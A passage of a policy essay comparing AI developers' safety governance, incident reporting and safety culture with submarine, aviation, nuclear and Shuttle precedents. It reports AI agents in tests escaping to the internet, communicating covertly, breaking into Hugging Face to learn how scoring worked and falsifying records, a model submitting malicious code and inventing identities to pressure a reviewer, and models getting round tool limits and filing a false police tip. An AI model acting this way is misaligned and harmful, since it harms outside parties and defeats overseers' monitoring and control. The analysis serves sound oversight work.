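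| Who decides | A senior Navy official | OpenAI's leadership, which can reject the group's advice | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who else can stop it | The programme manager, the technical authority or the safety office | A committee of the board | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the decision relies heavily on comparisons with competitors |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the expertise of the Navy's technical authority but not its veto. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove the leadership's power to override the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a launch, as Peters reported in The Verge in September 2024. But company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests, so it relies on information from the people it may need to overrule. NASA's safety staff had a similar disadvantage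 in meetings, where the programme almost always had more information and more analysts.

In July 2026 OpenAI also split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and gave its work to senior staff in other teams, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* points out that no single team now has an overview of all the risks. Specialists may judge risks in their own subjects better this way, but somebody still has to notice risks that span several subjects. No person or office in NASA's Shuttle programme was responsible for an overall risk assessment above the level of individual subsystems.

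Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has several jobs that SUBSAFE would separate. The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions to develop or release models, and receives reports of violations. The policy limits this concentration of power by requiring the board to approve policy changes, letting staff report violations to another executive, and requiring that at least one board member receive any complaint about the officer. But the board and the Trust ordinarily learn of a decision on a Risk Report only after the chief executive and the officer have made it.

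Anthropic needs their approval when its case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, an argument that a company under commercial pressure will find attractive. This extra check does not apply when Anthropic wrongly concludes that its own risk is low.

Anthropic has since relaxed its requirements for internal review and added a provision for outside review. In February 2026, it required "separate internal reviewers" to criticise each Risk Report. The current version of the procedures asks for comprehensive internal feedback but doesn't require the reviewers to be separate. In April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. These reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and their income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The income condition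 addresses the problem NASA created by making its safety experts depend on the programmes for money.

The Future of Life Institute, which gathered evidence until early June 2026, could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. It recommends that the company appoint an executive risk officer and commission an independent audit. Google DeepMind may have a clear internal rule, but staff and outsiders cannot hold the company to it if they have not seen it.

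The pause on Astra in August shows that OpenAI can choose to slow down, but not that anyone could have forced its leadership to do so. An organisation can tell whether its safety staff have a real veto only when they disagree with the people in charge. OpenAI has not said who decided on the pause.

A reasonable argument for giving a chief executive the final decision is that everyone then knows who is responsible. SUBSAFE also ends with one official's decision, but that official needs the agreement of people who do not manage the schedule. An AI company would find this harder to do, because the Navy's technical authority can compare a weld with a written requirement, while OpenAI's advisers have to judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, which leaves much more room for argument. A veto would still force the two sides to settle their disagreement before the launch.

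### Models in use before release

*Thresher* was lost during a test, so a check made only before normal service would have come too late. SUBSAFE therefore certifies a submarine before its sea trials and reviews it again before unrestricted operations. Many of the designers and senior managers go to sea on the trials, which gives them a personal reason to get the first certificate right.

Testing puts AI companies at risk, but much of the danger falls on outsiders. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's decision to run the test that led to the break-in. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that Anthropic's models similarly hacked three companies while running without the monitoring and filters used on public versions. In late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

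Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that models inside AI companies have not necessarily been through much safety testing. He also suspects that the tests companies publish before a release do not represent how those companies have used the model. If so, a good result would be weak evidence about the risk the company has already taken.

Some tests require weaker safeguards, because testers cannot measure a model's full abilities if it refuses the task. But removing a safeguard for a test changes the hazard, so someone other than the test's manager could be required to approve the isolation and monitoring that replace it. This approval would correspond to the Navy's certificate for sea trials.

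Current policies only partly do this. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before a model is widely available to staff. Anthropic promises to use each Risk Report to review internal deployments of its riskiest models since the previous report, explain how it made the decisions, and consider whether they still look reasonable. These reviews are useful for learning, but they cannot stop the deployments they examine. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but it does not require them to get the state's permission before that use begins.

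### How outside oversight failed on the 737 MAX

An outside regulator can overrule a company's leaders, but only on problems it knows about. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never employed enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft. The law lets it delegate much of this work to the manufacturer's own employees. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees did this work, and the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen staff.

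Boeing designed MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both 737 MAX crashes, for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It later extended the software to low speeds and allowed it to move the horizontal tail about four times as far each time it activated. After these changes, a false reading from a single sensor could make MCAS push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. This happened on both flights, and 346 people died.

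The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but information about changes to it reached different groups in fragments. In October 2019 an international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees who were doing the FAA's work. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. As a result, manuals and training materials for US airlines did not mention the system.

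Delegation to manufacturers can work. Air travel became extremely safe during decades in which the FAA relied on it, and a manufacturer's engineers usually understand a design better than anyone else. But a regulator that relies on them can lose the ability to tell when they are wrong. Congress kept delegation in its 2020 reform, but gave the FAA the power to approve the individuals who do the work and made it illegal for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with them.

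AI regulators could easily end up in a weaker position than the FAA. Developers run most of the tests, control access to the models and employ many of the people who know how to interpret the results. If a government asked a developer for a safety case but had nobody who could challenge it, its formal authority would have little practical effect.

### Outside tests and legal powers

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, usually by agreement with the developers. METR and other private evaluators do similar work. In October 2026 METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, which METR's researchers had found by testing the monitoring system with deep access. Outsiders can therefore find faults that a company has missed, but those who work by agreement depend on the developer for access and cannot order it to delay a release.

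Governments have more power, though it varies a good deal:

| Law | When it applies | Main outside check |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, including failure to follow its own published framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation |
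| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Independent auditors examine large developers every year |
| The EU's AI Act | Commission powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | The Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with annual sales of $50 billion, a 3% fine is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times New York's maximum fine for a first violation. The Commission can also keep a model off the European market, which matters more if the model is dangerous. None of the four laws requires a developer to get government approval before every release.

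Illinois's audits could give outsiders regular access without a special invitation. Their value will depend on what the auditors may examine and who pays them. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors will have a reason not to criticise a client they could lose. NASA's safety offices had the same conflict of interest.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, defends California's approach in SB 53. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives public bodies a role in checking it. That evidence can then guide stricter laws. This is a sensible way to learn about moderate risks, but it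 offers less protection if the first clear evidence of a danger is a catastrophe.

### Whether governments should approve models first

The US government has already overruled one developer's decision to release a model without a licensing law. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, and within days the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it. The Future of Life Institute says the department used an export-control directive and cited national security. Export controls can work quickly, but they don't give developers a safety standard they can prepare to meet before launch.

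In December 2026 Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* proposed a more regular procedure, with mandatory government testing before the release of the most advanced models and lighter scrutiny for less advanced ones. Governments would set the safety standards and pay for the expertise and secure facilities needed to test against them. They could build on methods companies already use but would keep authority over the requirements and the important decisions.

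Microsoft also wants limits on AI systems that do AI research, and wants them to tighten as the systems become more capable and need less human direction. For other dangerous abilities, legislators would authorise a series of measures in advance. A government could start by asking for information or more tests, and eventually restrict a developer's access to computing power. Highly consequential systems would also have a "safety brake" outside the developer's model that could pause or shut down unauthorised activity. Microsoft has a commercial interest in how such rules are written, because it sells AI and computing power and can afford compliance more easily than a small competitor. That interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason to examine the details.

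A government could require a test and publish the result without having the power to refuse a release. Requiring its approval would give it the veto that OpenAI's advisers lack, but would also make the regulator's mistakes more harmful. If officials demanded the wrong tests, companies might spend months on them while neglecting a danger the tests didn't cover. A slow process could also delay useful models, including ones that help defenders find and repair software flaws.

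Another objection is that a check before release comes too late for internal use, where several of the recent break-ins began. To cover those risks, a government would have to oversee training and testing inside the company, which would require far more staff and access. It might start with the most dangerous experiments, as SUBSAFE began with flooding and left other hazards to other programmes.

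Some researchers see industry bodies as a faster source of expertise. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) finds that such bodies have been important to safety in aviation and nuclear power, and argues that AI companies could use them without excessive burdens. After the Three Mile Island accident, for example, US nuclear operators founded an institute that inspects its members' plants. But a regulator can also shut down those operators' reactors, so their experience better supports using voluntary inspection alongside legal authority than in place of it.

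Whether mandatory approval would work depends heavily on whether governments can hire people with the expertise to challenge developers on technical questions. Few people have that expertise, and governments and developers both want to hire them. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its authors has joined the California office that receives developers' safety information, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

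## Reporting and investigating incidents

Even an expert AI regulator would need people to report problems, and those who notice them first often have reasons to keep quiet. Airlines and nuclear plants had the same difficulty. In the 1970s, each industry suffered a disaster that closely repeated a near miss at another company, and then built a system for passing on warnings.

### Near-miss reporting in aviation

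On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. A controller had cleared the crew for the approach while they were still far from the airport. The crew thought this meant they could safely descend to 1,800 feet, but the controller assumed they would keep clear of high ground themselves. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United then warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots received no warning.

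The FAA, the US aviation regulator, set up a programme for reporting near misses in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the work, and its Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send it reports. Analysts read each one and may telephone the sender for details. They then remove the sender's name, add many of the reports to a public database, and alert whoever can fix an urgent hazard.

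Senders also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can record the violation, but it will not fine or suspend a pilot who reported the event to NASA within ten days. The immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and pilots the FAA has found in violation within the past five years are not eligible.

Near misses are valuable partly because they are common enough to expose a hazard before it causes a crash. Suppose crews make a particular mistake 300 times for every crash it causes. Even if each crew has only a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report from the 299 harmless occasions is about 95%.

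NASA receives roughly 100,000 aviation safety reports a year and has collected more than two million. Nobody knows how many accidents they have prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports of one problem may mean only that more people chose to report it. The FAA and the industry also ran a joint programme that studied accidents and, later, near misses too. The FAA credits it with helping to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but aircraft, training and warning devices also improved in those years.

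### What an accident investigation contains

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates when an aircraft does crash. Its investigation of the TWA accident had the main parts of a full one. It began with a *timeline* of what the crew and controllers did and knew. The *immediate cause* was that the crew descended too early. The *organisational cause* was that air traffic procedures did not make clear who was responsible for keeping an aircraft away from the ground. The NTSB makes *recommendations* about who should change what. After the crash, the FAA clarified the procedures and required airliners to carry a device that warns of approaching ground. *Follow-up* means checking that the changes happen, so the NTSB keeps a public record of each recommendation and marks the response as acceptable or unacceptable.

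The FAA was partly responsible for the organisational cause in this case, and the main reason to keep investigators separate from a regulator is that the regulator may be at fault. Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975. The board cannot write rules or impose fines, but the department must respond to its recommendations within 90 days. The board has made more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967, and by its own count recipients have acted on about four-fifths, though that count treats a small change to a manual the same as an aircraft redesign.

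An independent investigator can still use the company's help. Airlines and manufacturers lend engineers who know the aircraft to the US National Transportation Safety Board, but they cannot send lawyers or insurers, and the board alone decides the probable cause. The law also bars people who sue for damages from using the board's conclusions as evidence, so cooperating carries less legal risk for a company. The board usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month and a final report after one or two years.

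### How nuclear operators learn from one another

In September 1977, eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, as the operators at Three Mile Island would later do. The core at Davis-Besse survived because the operators found the leak after about 20 minutes and the reactor was running at only 9% of full power. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but the operators at Three Mile Island never received the warning.

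US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. It collects reports of events at every plant, analyses the serious ones, and tells the other plants what to change. Its inspection teams, which include staff borrowed from other operators, visit each plant about every two years, check whether it has acted on earlier warnings, and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but announces them to the industry's assembled chief executives, and the operators' shared insurer considers them when it sets premiums.

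In 1980 a typical US reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year. By the late 1990s this happened less than once a year. Over a slightly longer period, the plants went from producing less than 60% of their maximum output to about 90%. INPO probably contributed to these improvements, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after 1979, and owners earn more from a reactor that keeps running.

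INPO's influence also depends on the regulator. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the commission shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty, and the owner then replaced its senior managers. Another drawback is that INPO's grades are secret, so outsiders cannot tell when its inspectors are wrong. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, damage that both INPO and the commission had missed.

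### OpenAI and the break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face also followed near misses, but these happened inside the same company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in May AI agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving one another messages on a service meant for installing software. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed both problems around then.

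On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, security staff found that agents had taken control of the service. They revoked the agents' access and blocked the known weaknesses, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The people leading the response did not yet understand that agents were communicating or why it mattered.

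The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had noticed it. OpenAI received its own alert on 19 July, informed Hugging Face the next day and told the public the day after. It went public two days after detecting the activity, but nearly eight weeks after its staff first saw agents on the internet.

OpenAI investigated with help from outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research to study how the models had behaved. In July OpenAI (2026) had said that the models were trying to obtain the solutions to the test. But the researchers' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that the agents could already produce the required answers, but wrongly believed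 that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. About 700 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. Hiding the solutions better would therefore not have removed their reason for breaking in.

The company named several organisational causes. Pachocki said it had underestimated the model and was not monitoring it, and it had also failed to pass early warnings to the right people. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The test was also faulty. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

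Besides deciding to rewrite its framework, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory when models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use software tools in training or tests. It is writing clearer rules on who must respond to a warning, who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. It is also training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. OpenAI left the question of how its staff handled the warnings to a separate review, which was still under way when the company published its findings on 26 August.

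### The UK AI Security Institute's cyber test

A week after OpenAI's announcement, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which seven models made 122 attempts at hacking challenges on simulated networks. In ten of these attempts, a model also acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the reviewer. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

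The behaviour began on 25 July. Security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour, and AISI published its account a week later. AISI had deliberately given the models open internet access, a risk it had judged acceptable for earlier models. It admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Pachocki gave a similar explanation for the Hugging Face break-in. Both organisations had relied on a judgement about weaker models, and neither was using monitoring designed for its test.

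Staff at AISI must now justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. The institute also decided to add monitoring that can block actions as they happen. Mistakes in the instructions had made some tasks look impossible, so it decided to check that the intended solution to each task works.

In August, AISI could not say whether Mythos 5 had believed that the people it targeted were part of a simulation. If it had, telling it they were real might have prevented the attack. AISI (2026) tested this by replaying the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. AISI published this result on 23 October, the same day that Anthropic, the model's developer, published a separate analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had also announced plans for an independent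 review by METR.

### Anthropic's models on real websites

On 9 October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases in which Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, reached restricted data, and got round limits on a browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and called the impact minimal. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, and so gave less detail than it otherwise would have.

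In the Philadelphia case, someone had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, it filled in a form on a police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip went into the spam records and never reached investigators. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted.

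Anthropic's main explanation was "persistence", its term for a model's tendency to work around an obstacle instead of stopping. The company is changing its training to reduce this and has suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations. Persistence explains the model's conduct in most cases, but an accident investigator would also ask who approved a task that let the model submit forms on random live websites, and why the company took so long to find out what had happened.

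According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's July review found three break-ins but missed a set of records containing a fourth, from January. Staff came across those records in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records and found no other case as severe. All four break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which had mistakenly connected the tests to the internet.

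### How the disclosures compare

| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigated | OpenAI and its advisers, with METR and Redwood Research on the models' behaviour | AISI, and Anthropic separately | Anthropic |
| Timeline | Detailed, from May to July | Dates of the behaviour, the alert and the response | Less detail, to protect the organisations affected |
| Immediate cause | Agents tried to cheat on difficult or impossible tasks | Models went outside the test to complete it | Models worked around obstacles |
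| Organisational cause named | Underestimated the model, did not monitor it, and did not pass on warnings | Did not reconsider an accepted risk | The main explanation concerns the model |
| What changed | Monitoring, isolation, training and rules for stopping tests | Internet access, monitoring and test design | Training and internet access |
| When the public learned | 10 days after the break-in began | 10 days after the behaviour began | 83 days after the false tip |
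| Who checks that the changes work | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |

OpenAI and AISI handled the first parts of an investigation fairly well, since both published a timeline and admitted their own mistakes. Follow-up is weaker in all three cases, because the organisation that made the mistake also decides whether the mistake has been fixed. METR or another outsider can test the changes if invited, but nobody has to respond to its recommendations within 90 days.

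The events in the table differ in seriousness and in the kind of failure involved. A false tip in a spam folder does not need a 100-page report, and Anthropic might reasonably spend its investigators' time on the break-ins. In August, ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's was the only recently reported case in which a model had escaped from a closed test. In the others, somebody had given the model internet access, deliberately or by mistake. Giving a model access is easier to prevent than an escape through unknown flaws.

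### Reporting deadlines

| Rule | What an organisation must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Accidents and listed serious incidents, such as a fire in flight | Immediately |
| US nuclear power | Emergencies and other listed events | One to eight hours for most urgent events, with a written report within 60 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred |
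| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

An airline has to report an accident quickly because investigators need to reach the site before anyone moves the wreckage or records over the cockpit tapes. Digital evidence can disappear too. When OpenAI's engineers rebuilt the service in July, they cleared the agents' first message board, although they had preserved a copy of the storage.

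The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. An airline has to report a fire in flight even if the crew puts it out and nobody is hurt. Under SB 53, by contrast, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to produce it.

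The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the rule on deception could have required OpenAI to report it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified their own records on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts examined. But a lawyer could dispute whether this deceived OpenAI in the legal sense, or whether a hacking test counts as a test designed to produce deception. The false tip was clearly not a critical safety incident, and the rule did not apply to AISI because it is a government body, not a developer.

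California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so a company that does not look for incidents can comply without reporting any. In a Carnegie report, Ziosi and co-authors advise the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Counting near misses as incidents and requiring developers to search their test records regularly would both help.

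### Disclosure without an independent investigator

AI developers can fairly say that they disclose more than the law requires. SB 53 would have allowed OpenAI to report confidentially to the state, but the company published a long technical account that included several embarrassing facts. Anthropic's disclosure of the false tip is stronger evidence, because the police had not noticed the tip and would probably never have traced it to the company. OpenAI had less choice about its first announcement, since Hugging Face had already made the break-in public and was investigating it.

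But a company that discloses voluntarily decides which questions to answer. For the Hugging Face break-in, one of the most important questions is why staff let the test continue on 27 June. An NTSB investigator would interview them, find out whether they knew what another team had seen in May, and ask who could have overruled them. Wijk and colleagues were there to study the models. OpenAI limited their review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned remedies.

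Wijk and colleagues had six days on the premises and had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues say the text marks any removals that were important to their conclusions. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their decisions about the text. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right to enter would not have to worry about being invited back.

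The investigators' access to data affected what they found. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" when OpenAI provided fuller data on the last visit. OpenAI deserves credit for providing it, but could have refused. Jackson and Ford object that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". Cotra, another member of the team, also thinks the public should not have to rely on companies to volunteer.

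An independent board for AI would have to compete with the companies for experts, as a regulator would, and it would handle commercial secrets and unpatched security flaws. If its final report took two years, developers would long since have replaced the models it described. The NTSB has partial answers to these problems. It borrows company engineers, publishes early facts within weeks and can issue urgent recommendations before it finishes an investigation. AI companies might cooperate less if they feared lawsuits, but Congress could bar the board's conclusions from being used as evidence in those suits, as it does in aviation.

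METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This first step would not need a new agency. A shared log could also give staff the protection that pilots have, so that an engineer who promptly reported a misconfigured test would not be punished for the mistake. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, could run the log. Simpson and colleagues address some of their recommendations from aviation and nuclear power to this group. However, the Forum belongs to the developers, so it would have INPO's weakness without the backing of a regulator like the one that shut Peach Bottom.

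Sharing near misses sooner might have helped in 2026. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and models in AISI's test began acting against real people four days later. AISI could hardly have redesigned its tests in that time, and it had deliberately given the models internet access. But in late May, OpenAI's staff had already seen agents reach the internet without permission. If the company had recognised that this mattered and warned other testers then, AISI would have had about two months to reconsider its rules.

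## Safety culture and the evidence for it in AI companies

A reporting rule is useful only if people recognise what is worth reporting. In May 2026, OpenAI's staff saw agents on the internet and did not treat it as serious. People's response to such signs depends largely on their organisation's *safety culture*, the shared habits and priorities that determine how it treats safety in practice. Outsiders who read a company's rules still have to infer its safety culture from what its people do.

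### From Chernobyl to a definition

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing an emergency power supply when one of the reactors exploded. They had disabled safety systems and let the power fall so low that the reactor became unstable. When they pressed the shutdown button, the graphite tips of the control rods briefly sped up the reaction instead of stopping it. Soviet engineers had noticed this effect at a plant in Lithuania in 1983, but nobody had made sure that Chernobyl's operators understood it.

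Later that year, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its report on the accident. The group at first put most of the blame on the operators. In 1992 it gave more weight to the reactor's design and found that designers and regulators had also lacked a safety culture.

Because people were using the term loosely, the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). Safety culture is the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that gives nuclear safety overriding priority, so that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". Nobody can observe an attitude directly, so the group described habits that reveal it:

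- **A questioning attitude.** Before starting a task, people ask what could go wrong, what would follow, and whether they know enough to proceed.
- **A rigorous and prudent approach.** They follow the procedure even when they know a quicker way, and they stop and think when something unexpected happens.
- **Communication.** They record unusual results as well as routine ones, and pass information to others.

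In a strong safety culture, managers also do not base bonuses on output alone, and they provide enough staff for people to work without undue haste. They treat most errors as something to learn from, and they punish gross negligence without giving anyone a reason to hide mistakes. The way a manager talks to staff when a safety problem delays restarting a nuclear reactor is revealing.

The group expected every organisation to respond, "But this is what we do already". It also warned that good practices are not enough if people carry them out mechanically. A company can therefore have every recommended procedure and still have a poor safety culture.

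### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* is a well-documented example of a safety culture going wrong. Each of the Shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch the rings. In 1977 a test showed that the joints opened slightly under pressure instead of closing, and NASA engineers called the design unacceptable. On the Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one ring. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that nobody mentioned this at the top-level review before the next flight.

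In 1982 NASA accepted that the second ring might not seal if the first one failed, and officially stopped counting it as a backup. Its rules required a backup, so managers granted a waiver. Many of them still believed the second ring would nearly always work.

After more damage in February 1984, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, calculated that hot gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a sealing ring. In the laboratory, a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed. NASA approved the next flight on that margin of about 5%. In April 1985, a ring in a different type of joint lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and gas damaged its backup too. NASA placed a formal restriction on launches, but the manager of the booster programme waived it for six flights in a row.

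On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) for Challenger's launch the next morning. The coldest joint on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had leaked past its seals. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal the joints too slowly. In a telephone conference that evening, the company recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy, an engineering manager at NASA, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch.

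Thiokol's staff left the call for half an hour to talk among themselves. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, and Boisjoly recalled that no engineer argued for it. A senior manager then asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, reversed the recommendation not to launch. When NASA asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, nobody spoke.

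The Presidential Commission learned that no safety specialist spoke either, because nobody had thought to invite one. The two senior officials responsible for the launch never heard about the argument. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission that "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe. Normally, Thiokol had to show that its boosters were ready. Lund said he realised only days later that the roles had switched. The switch mattered because the engineers had little data. Boisjoly had been trying since October to get measurements of how cold affected the rubber, and he could not quantify his concern when NASA asked him to. Under the usual rule, the missing data would have been a reason to wait. NASA's managers made the same reversal during *Columbia*'s last flight,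 17 years later.

The managers remembered the evening differently. Hardy called it a full discussion, much like many others before a flight. Mulloy said he had only questioned Thiokol's interpretation of the data, and that Thiokol itself had asked for the break.

That night, the managers compared only the flights with damaged seals, which showed no clear pattern with temperature, although the flight records also covered the undamaged flights. When the commission included those, the pattern was clear. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had damage in the main booster joints, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about one in 300.

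### Normalisation of deviance

Feynman, who served on the commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, in which each survival makes the next shot seem safer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research expecting to find that managers had knowingly broken rules. She traced the decisions through the archives and found that the apparent violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules", as she told Times Higher Education in *Risk in the rules*. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as saying that the commission mistook a formal waiver procedure for reckless disregard of requirements.

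In her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Diane Vaughan used the term *normalisation of deviance* for the way people gradually come to accept a departure from their own standard until they no longer see it as one. At NASA, engineers repeatedly found a sign of danger, officially recorded it, analysed it and officially accepted the risk, and then the Shuttle flew. Each time, they compared the new damage with what they had accepted before, rather than with the original standard. In the 1970s the standard was that no hot gas should reach the O-rings, but by 1984 engineers were asking how many hundredths of an inch of a ring the gas could burn away.

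Vaughan told the magazine Astronomy that NASA kept finding and fixing problems until accepting the failure was "normal and routine", which didn't require anyone to make one large, reckless decision. The fixes appeared to work because the Shuttle kept returning, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* points out.

Her claim that people followed the rules is mostly persuasive, but managers broke at least one. NASA required them to report a launch restriction to the next level up, and they did not report this one. That breach cannot explain the whole pattern, because launches continued after NASA's headquarters received a detailed briefing on the damage in August 1985. The commission thought this briefing was enough to require a repair before the next flight.

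The disagreement affects the remedy. Punishing rule-breakers would do little about a danger that everyone had accepted through the proper procedure. It would help more to compare each new result with the original limit, and to bring in reviewers who had not approved the earlier exceptions.

### Whether good management can be enough

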